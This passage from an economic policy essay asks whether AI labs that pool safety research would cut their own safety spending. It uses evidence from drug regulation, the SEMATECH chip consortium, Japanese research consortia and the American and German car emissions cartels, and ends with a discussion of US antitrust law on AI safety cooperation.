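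Drug companies can't save money by relying entirely on each other's safety work. In the United States, a company has to apply to the FDA before it starts human trials, and international guidelines call for toxicity studies in rodents and other animals first. The company then has to show in human trials that its own drug is safe enough. Another company's results for a different molecule may help it design these studies but generally can't replace them.

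Such a requirement sets a minimum for spending, which can turn savings from sharing into extra protection. In the earlier example, two labs with interchangeable work would each spend $100 million alone, but $66.7 million if they shared half of that work. If each had to spend at least $80 million on its own work, each would get the equivalent of $120 million in protection from its own $80 million and half of the other's. A minimum of $60 million would have no effect because both labs would already spend more.

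Drug regulators mostly require evidence rather than a fixed amount of spending, so better methods can still lower the cost of meeting their standards. Sharing also affects the optional tests that companies do before the required ones. Briggs and colleagues report that most companies run a small one- or two-week animal study to predict how a drug will do in the larger, more expensive studies.

Suppose a company runs such a pilot on ten molecules, at $200,000 each, and five go on to required studies costing $2 million each. It spends $12 million on safety in all. If a shared database lets it reject four bad molecules without a pilot, its safety spending falls to $11.2 million. But if the database also helps it choose better molecules, so that six are good enough to go on to the required studies, its safety spending rises to $13.2 million.

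Shared research can also lead regulators to raise the minimum testing they require. After reports that some drugs caused a dangerous heart rhythm, torsades de pointes, the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute, another research consortium, studied which laboratory and animal tests could predict the problem. Its results supported an international guideline on testing new drugs for this risk. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, an account of the institute's work, credits the guideline with largely eliminating unexpected cases from approved drugs. The institute has an interest in this conclusion, and regulators also introduced guidance on heart tests in human trials around the same time. But the case shows that companies that share a test can end up having to pay for it on every new drug.

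The White House accord doesn't set a comparable minimum for AI labs, because it doesn't require them to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. A lab that receives a rival's findings can therefore cut its own testing without breaking the accord.

Such a rule would also be harder to write for AI. A drug company tests a molecule that stays the same after approval, while a lab can update a model or give it new tools after release. A fixed list of tests could quickly become outdated, and labs might stop looking for dangers that weren't on it. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could help update the list with what labs have learned from each other. If regulators or large customers then required every lab to run those tests on its own models, sharing a good test would add to labs' safety costs instead of replacing their work.

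## Evidence from chipmakers and carmakers

None of the drug consortia published what its members spent on their own safety testing. Chipmakers left better records because publicly traded American companies report their research spending every year. Economists have used these reports to check whether members of a large research consortium changed their budgets after joining. The consortium studied how to make chips, not safety, but the economists' work comes closest to measuring how pooling research affects members' own spending.

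In two car industry cases concerning harm to the public, companies cooperated on cleaner exhaust, and competition authorities accused them of also agreeing not to outdo each other.

### SEMATECH and its members' budgets

In 1987, fourteen American chip companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH to improve the machines and methods for making chips. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the US Department of Defense paid almost half. Each member had to contribute 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also sent engineers to work at SEMATECH's site in Texas for 6 to 30 months. The companies remained free to do any research they liked in-house.

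Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two explanations of SEMATECH's purpose. Under the sharing hypothesis, companies had been duplicating each other's research, and SEMATECH allowed them to do it once, which should lower members' research spending. Under the commitment hypothesis, companies had been neglecting research that would help all of them, and joining committed them to paying for it, which should raise their spending.

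They describe what a member gains from the consortium with a formula much like the one for two labs that pool their safety work:

z = x + 2θS

Here x is the member's own research, S is the total that all members contribute, and θ is the share of the consortium's research that the member can use. The 2 is there because the government matches each dollar.

Suppose all fourteen SEMATECH members are the same size and each contributes 1 percent of its sales. SEMATECH then does research worth 28 percent of one member's sales. A member that can use a tenth of it gets research worth 2.8 percent of its sales for a fee of 1 percent. If this research replaces the member's own, the member can cut its own research by 2.8 percent of sales and still know as much as before. Its total research spending, including the fee, falls by 1.8 percent of sales. If SEMATECH did only research that no member would have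 done alone, members would cut nothing, and their spending would rise by the amount of the fee.

To see which happened, Irwin and Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies between 1970 and 1993. Their sample had 71 companies but only 6 of the 14 members, because it left out companies such as IBM whose main business wasn't chips. After SEMATECH began, members' average research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, while other companies' rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Part of that difference may have come from new companies that did a lot of research for their size. After allowing for company age, other lasting differences between companies and industry-wide trends, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales.

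Using the 1.4 percent figure, they estimated that the members in the sample, which spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, would have spent about $2.5 billion without SEMATECH. This is a cut of about 12 percent for the members and 9 percent for the whole sample. In the formula, a fall of 1.4 percent of sales requires a θ of only about 0.09, so members could have cut this much even if they had little use for most of what SEMATECH did.

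Irwin and Klenow concluded that the sharing hypothesis fitted better, and that members had acquired the same knowledge for less money. The fall in spending is consistent with this but doesn't show that members knew as much as before. Their productivity would be a better guide, but the estimates of it were too imprecise to be useful. Irwin and Klenow also asked all fourteen members directly. Only five replied. Three said SEMATECH hadn't changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

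SEMATECH could rely on its members' contributions because it required them. Irwin and Klenow point out that, without a required minimum, companies would have contributed next to nothing and used what the others paid for. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is voluntary, so if its members cut their own research in the same way, there might be little shared research to replace it.

### The dispute over the estimate

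Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and couldn't reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of figures in their table. They had also reported one estimate as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, but Flamm and Wang got about 0.01. When Flamm and Wang gave larger companies more weight, their estimate matched the published fall of 1.53 points.

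The comparison group was also a poor match. All six members in the sample made a broad range of chips, but only five of the other companies did, and twelve weren't directly involved in making chips. When Flamm and Wang kept only the broad producers, the estimated fall ranged from 0.2 to 1.35 points, and none of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. With more companies and five more years of data, the result for broad producers ranged from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 2.3, depending on whether large companies were weighted more heavily.

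Flamm and Wang still thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, though there is little reason to be confident in the figure of $300 million a year.

They also objected to treating lower spending as proof of the sharing hypothesis. Companies that decide on research together may agree to do less of it if little of the benefit spills over, as the theory of joint budgeting predicts. Savings could also attract new companies to the industry, and their research would offset some of the members' cuts. Members paid more into SEMATECH after government funding ended in 1996 than they had before, so they evidently found it worth the money.

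Sharing can also raise research spending even when companies don't need to learn from others, as one of Flamm and Wang's examples shows. Suppose two companies each have a $30 million project that would earn $80 million but first requires $60 million of preliminary research. Neither would go ahead alone, because the total cost of $90 million is more than the project would earn. If they split the preliminary research, both go ahead. Each spends $30 million on that research and $30 million on its own project, so their combined spending rises from nothing to $120 million.

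If each project would earn $100 million instead, both companies would go ahead even without splitting the preliminary research. Splitting it would then lower their combined spending from $180 million to $120 million. Building a realistic environment for testing whether a model would sabotage its developer might be preliminary research of this kind. Sharing the environment would save money for labs that already run such tests and might persuade others to start.

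### Why research rose in Japan

The Japanese government began promoting research consortia in 1959, partly because it had to phase out subsidies to individual companies. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies that took part often spent more on research and were more productive at it than companies that took part less. In the version published in 1998, joining one more consortium raised a company's yearly research spending by about 2 percent. Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, adds that joining one more raised patents per dollar of research by 4 to 8 percent.

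The main difference from SEMATECH may be who the members were. Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, followed 155 companies for up to six years before and after they first joined a consortium, along with 112 similar companies that hadn't joined. She scored each consortium from 0, if all its members came from one industry, towards 1 as they came from more industries.

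Joining a consortium with a score of 0 lowered a company's research spending by 34 percent, while a score of 1 would raise it by 38 percent. The average consortium scored 0.8 and raised spending by 13 percent, even though government subsidies replaced some of the money companies would have spent themselves. (These figures treat changes in logarithms as percentages. The exact extremes are a fall of about 29 percent and a rise of about 46 percent.) Leaving subsidies aside, joining raises spending when the score is above about 0.47, close to the score of a consortium split evenly between two industries.

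Sakakibara explains this with absorptive capacity, a company's ability to use outside knowledge, which depends on doing its own research. A camera maker and an electronics company have more to teach each other than two camera makers do, but each needs its own research to use what it learns. Japanese companies that joined consortia usually set up in-house groups to absorb the results. Members from different industries also have less reason to worry about helping a competitor. SEMATECH's members came from a narrow set of industries, so saving money on similar research mattered more there.

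But a company that joins a diverse consortium may already be planning to spend more. Sakakibara notes that Japanese companies often used consortia to explore new lines of business. A camera maker that wanted to enter electronics would probably have raised its research budget anyway, and might have joined a consortium with electronics companies as part of the same plan. Comparing each company with its own past doesn't remove this problem, because the plan and the consortium would have started at about the same time.

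Japanese companies also had fewer other ways to learn from each other. Many large companies employed people for life, and researchers seldom moved to a competitor. AI researchers change employers far more often and take much of what they know with them, so a formal pool may add less to what frontier labs already learn from each other.

An index like Sakakibara's might wrongly class the Frontier Model Forum as a diverse consortium, because its members' main businesses are in different industries, such as retail for Amazon and advertising for Meta. But their AI researchers train similar models and look for similar dangers. For predicting safety spending, the Forum probably resembles SEMATECH more than it does the average Japanese consortium.

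This may not be bad for results. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Branstetter and Sakakibara counted patents in the fields each consortium was meant to advance. In their strictest comparison with companies outside the consortia, members gained only about 5 percent in patents. Members gained more when they had worked on similar technologies before and when the consortium did basic research. The size of the consortium's budget made little difference.

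Consortia of companies from different industries raised research spending most, but consortia of companies with similar technology seem to have produced more patents. Both can be true because similar companies can more easily use each other's results and have less need to repeat the research. If frontier labs pooled their safety research, they could likewise produce better research while each lab spent less on it.

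### Telling spillovers from rivalry

Branstetter and Sakakibara also found some evidence that consortia did worse when their members sold competing products, though it disappeared in the strictest tests. This effect is hard to measure because companies with similar technology often compete for the same customers. If one company's research helps another company through spillovers but also takes sales from it, the two effects can offset each other in the data.

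Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, a study of about 700 American companies between 1981 and 2001. They measured how close each pair of companies was in technology by comparing the fields in which they held patents, and how close they were in the market by comparing what they sold. IBM and Intel, for example, had similar technology but mostly sold different products, whereas IBM and Apple also competed to sell computers.

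Bloom and colleagues found that a company's productivity and market value rose when companies with similar technology did more research, but its market value fell when its product-market rivals did. The gain from spillovers was larger than the loss from rivalry. They estimated that a dollar of research returned about 55 cents a year to society and 21 cents to the company that paid for it. To check that research caused these effects, they used changes in tax credits that made research cheaper for some companies than for others.

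Bloom and colleagues also found some evidence that a company does more research when its product-market rivals do, which would make rivals' research budgets strategic complements. If that holds for safety, a lab that cuts its safety budget after joining a pool might lead others to cut theirs. But they studied knowledge that spread without any agreement, and a pool might affect companies differently.

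Frontier labs use similar technology and sell similar products. Pooling jailbreak reports should mostly produce spillovers between them, but a lab could lose some customers by sharing training methods that also improve capability.

### The American smog agreement

By the early 1950s, Los Angeles had severe smog, and scientists had linked much of it to car exhaust. Pollution control was a poor investment for a carmaker because a device that cleaned the exhaust made the car more expensive, while most of the benefit went to people who hadn't bought it.

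In 1955 the main American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution control without charging royalties. Each company could use the others' inventions in its own cars and build on what they found. But each had less to gain from its own research, because it could not earn royalties from the others on a better device or keep the device to itself.

In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of using the agreement to slow down the technology. According to the complaint, they had agreed that none would seek publicity for solving the problem alone, and that they would install new devices only on dates they had all accepted. They had also agreed to appraise outsiders' patents jointly and to insist that each company could buy the rights on terms as good as any other's, so an outside inventor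 couldn't expect them to bid against each other.

In one of the episodes, California law made exhaust controls compulsory once regulators had approved at least two workable devices. The carmakers said they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June 1964 California approved four devices from companies outside the car industry, which made controls compulsory for the 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date with their own systems.

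The law gave each carmaker a reason to hold back, because a successful device could lead to a requirement for all carmakers. But it also let outsiders end the delay. If frontier labs agreed on when a safety measure was ready, independent researchers and smaller companies could similarly help regulators judge whether the labs were right.

The carmakers settled the case in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license the shared patents royalty-free to anyone. There was no trial, so no court decided whether they had delayed the technology or how much research they would have done without the agreement. The case shows how companies could use a patent pool to hide an agreement to do less, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

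### The German emissions agreement

The German case has clearer findings. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for restricting competition on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million because it told the Commission about the cartel.

The technology used AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars inject into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust more thoroughly but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and they told each other how much AdBlue they expected a car to use. The Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and that the agreement removed each company's doubt about whether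 a rival would do so.

In this case, the Commission objected to the companies' agreement not to compete on doing better than the emissions limits required. It didn't accuse them of breaking those limits, and the case was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests.

To see why companies might want such an agreement, suppose that cleaner exhaust costs a carmaker €50 per car. If only one of two carmakers offers it, that carmaker gains customers worth €80 per car and the other loses the same amount. If both offer it, neither gains customers. Each will offer it whatever the other does, so both spend €50 per car and the air is cleaner. If they agreed not to offer it, each would save €50 per car and the public would lose the cleaner air.

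If the carmakers instead share their technology and cut the cost to €30, each still offers cleaner exhaust. Their spending falls by 40 percent and the air is just as clean. Sharing technology and agreeing not to compete both lower spending, so a researcher would need to look at the protection people received, as well as the companies' budgets, to tell a useful exchange from a cartel.

The Commission made a similar distinction when it told the companies that several parts of their cooperation raised no concerns, including a standard opening for filling the tank, discussions of AdBlue's quality and joint work on software for controlling the dose. These helped the technology work without preventing any company from cleaning its exhaust more thoroughly.

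A common test for dangerous capabilities among AI labs would resemble the standard filler opening, while an understanding that no lab will test more than a common standard requires would resemble the agreement on tank sizes. The same document could lead to either. Labs can still compete on safety if the planned standards authority sets a minimum and publishes how far each lab exceeds it. But if its members come to treat the minimum as all that any of them will do, spending could fall at the labs that had been doing more.

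### What American competition law allows

The main American law on such agreements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as those to fix prices, as illegal without asking whether they had any benefits. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that fear of a lawsuit may stop labs from cooperating even if they would win the case. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that legal caution may have been one reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination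 the law permits. Labs have an interest in asking for more freedom to cooperate, so their requests don't show how much useful work the law has prevented.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some protection from antitrust liability. Congress passed the original version in 1984 to encourage joint research, and SEMATECH was one of the ventures that followed. Courts must judge the ventures it covers by the rule of reason. Members who notify the government of their venture and later lose an antitrust case pay only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead thinks that well-designed AI safety projects could qualify, since the act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information.

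The act doesn't protect agreements that restrict output. If labs agreed to pause development when a model showed a dangerous capability, a court might see the pause as a limit on the supply of AI. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. The German case is a reason to draft such an exception narrowly, since labs could describe a commercially convenient delay as a precaution.

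The act also generally doesn't protect agreements about members' other research, unless they are needed to keep a member from misusing the venture's secrets. Labs could therefore set up a joint safety institute under the act, but they would have less protection if they also agreed on a minimum or maximum amount of safety research for each to do separately. Losing the protection doesn't make an agreement illegal, and a minimum would be much easier to defend than a maximum under the rule of reason. Still, a minimum would carry some legal uncertainty, even though it could stop labs from cutting their own research and relying on shared work instead.

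The antitrust protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may cover warnings that labs share with each other, as long as Congress renews the act. A report of an attempt to steal a model seems likely to qualify, but it is less clear whether a finding about a model's ability to deceive its developers would. Felstead suggests adding an explicit exemption for AI risks or passing a separate law.

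General guidance has become scarcer. In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued joint guidelines for cooperation among competitors, which included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policies and no longer reflected how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the commission's chair, voted against the withdrawal, and his dissent gave Felstead some hope of a replacement.

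Neither agency appears to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation since the plan for a standards authority became public in September 2026. A 2004 amendment extended the 1984 act to organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies taking part. A body run by three labs might not count as balanced.

The labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states how it would view a particular proposal. They would have to describe the arrangement in detail, including what members would tell each other and whether any member could go beyond the common standard. The answer could reassure them about that arrangement, but they might need another review if they later wanted to share unreleased models or agree on a pause.
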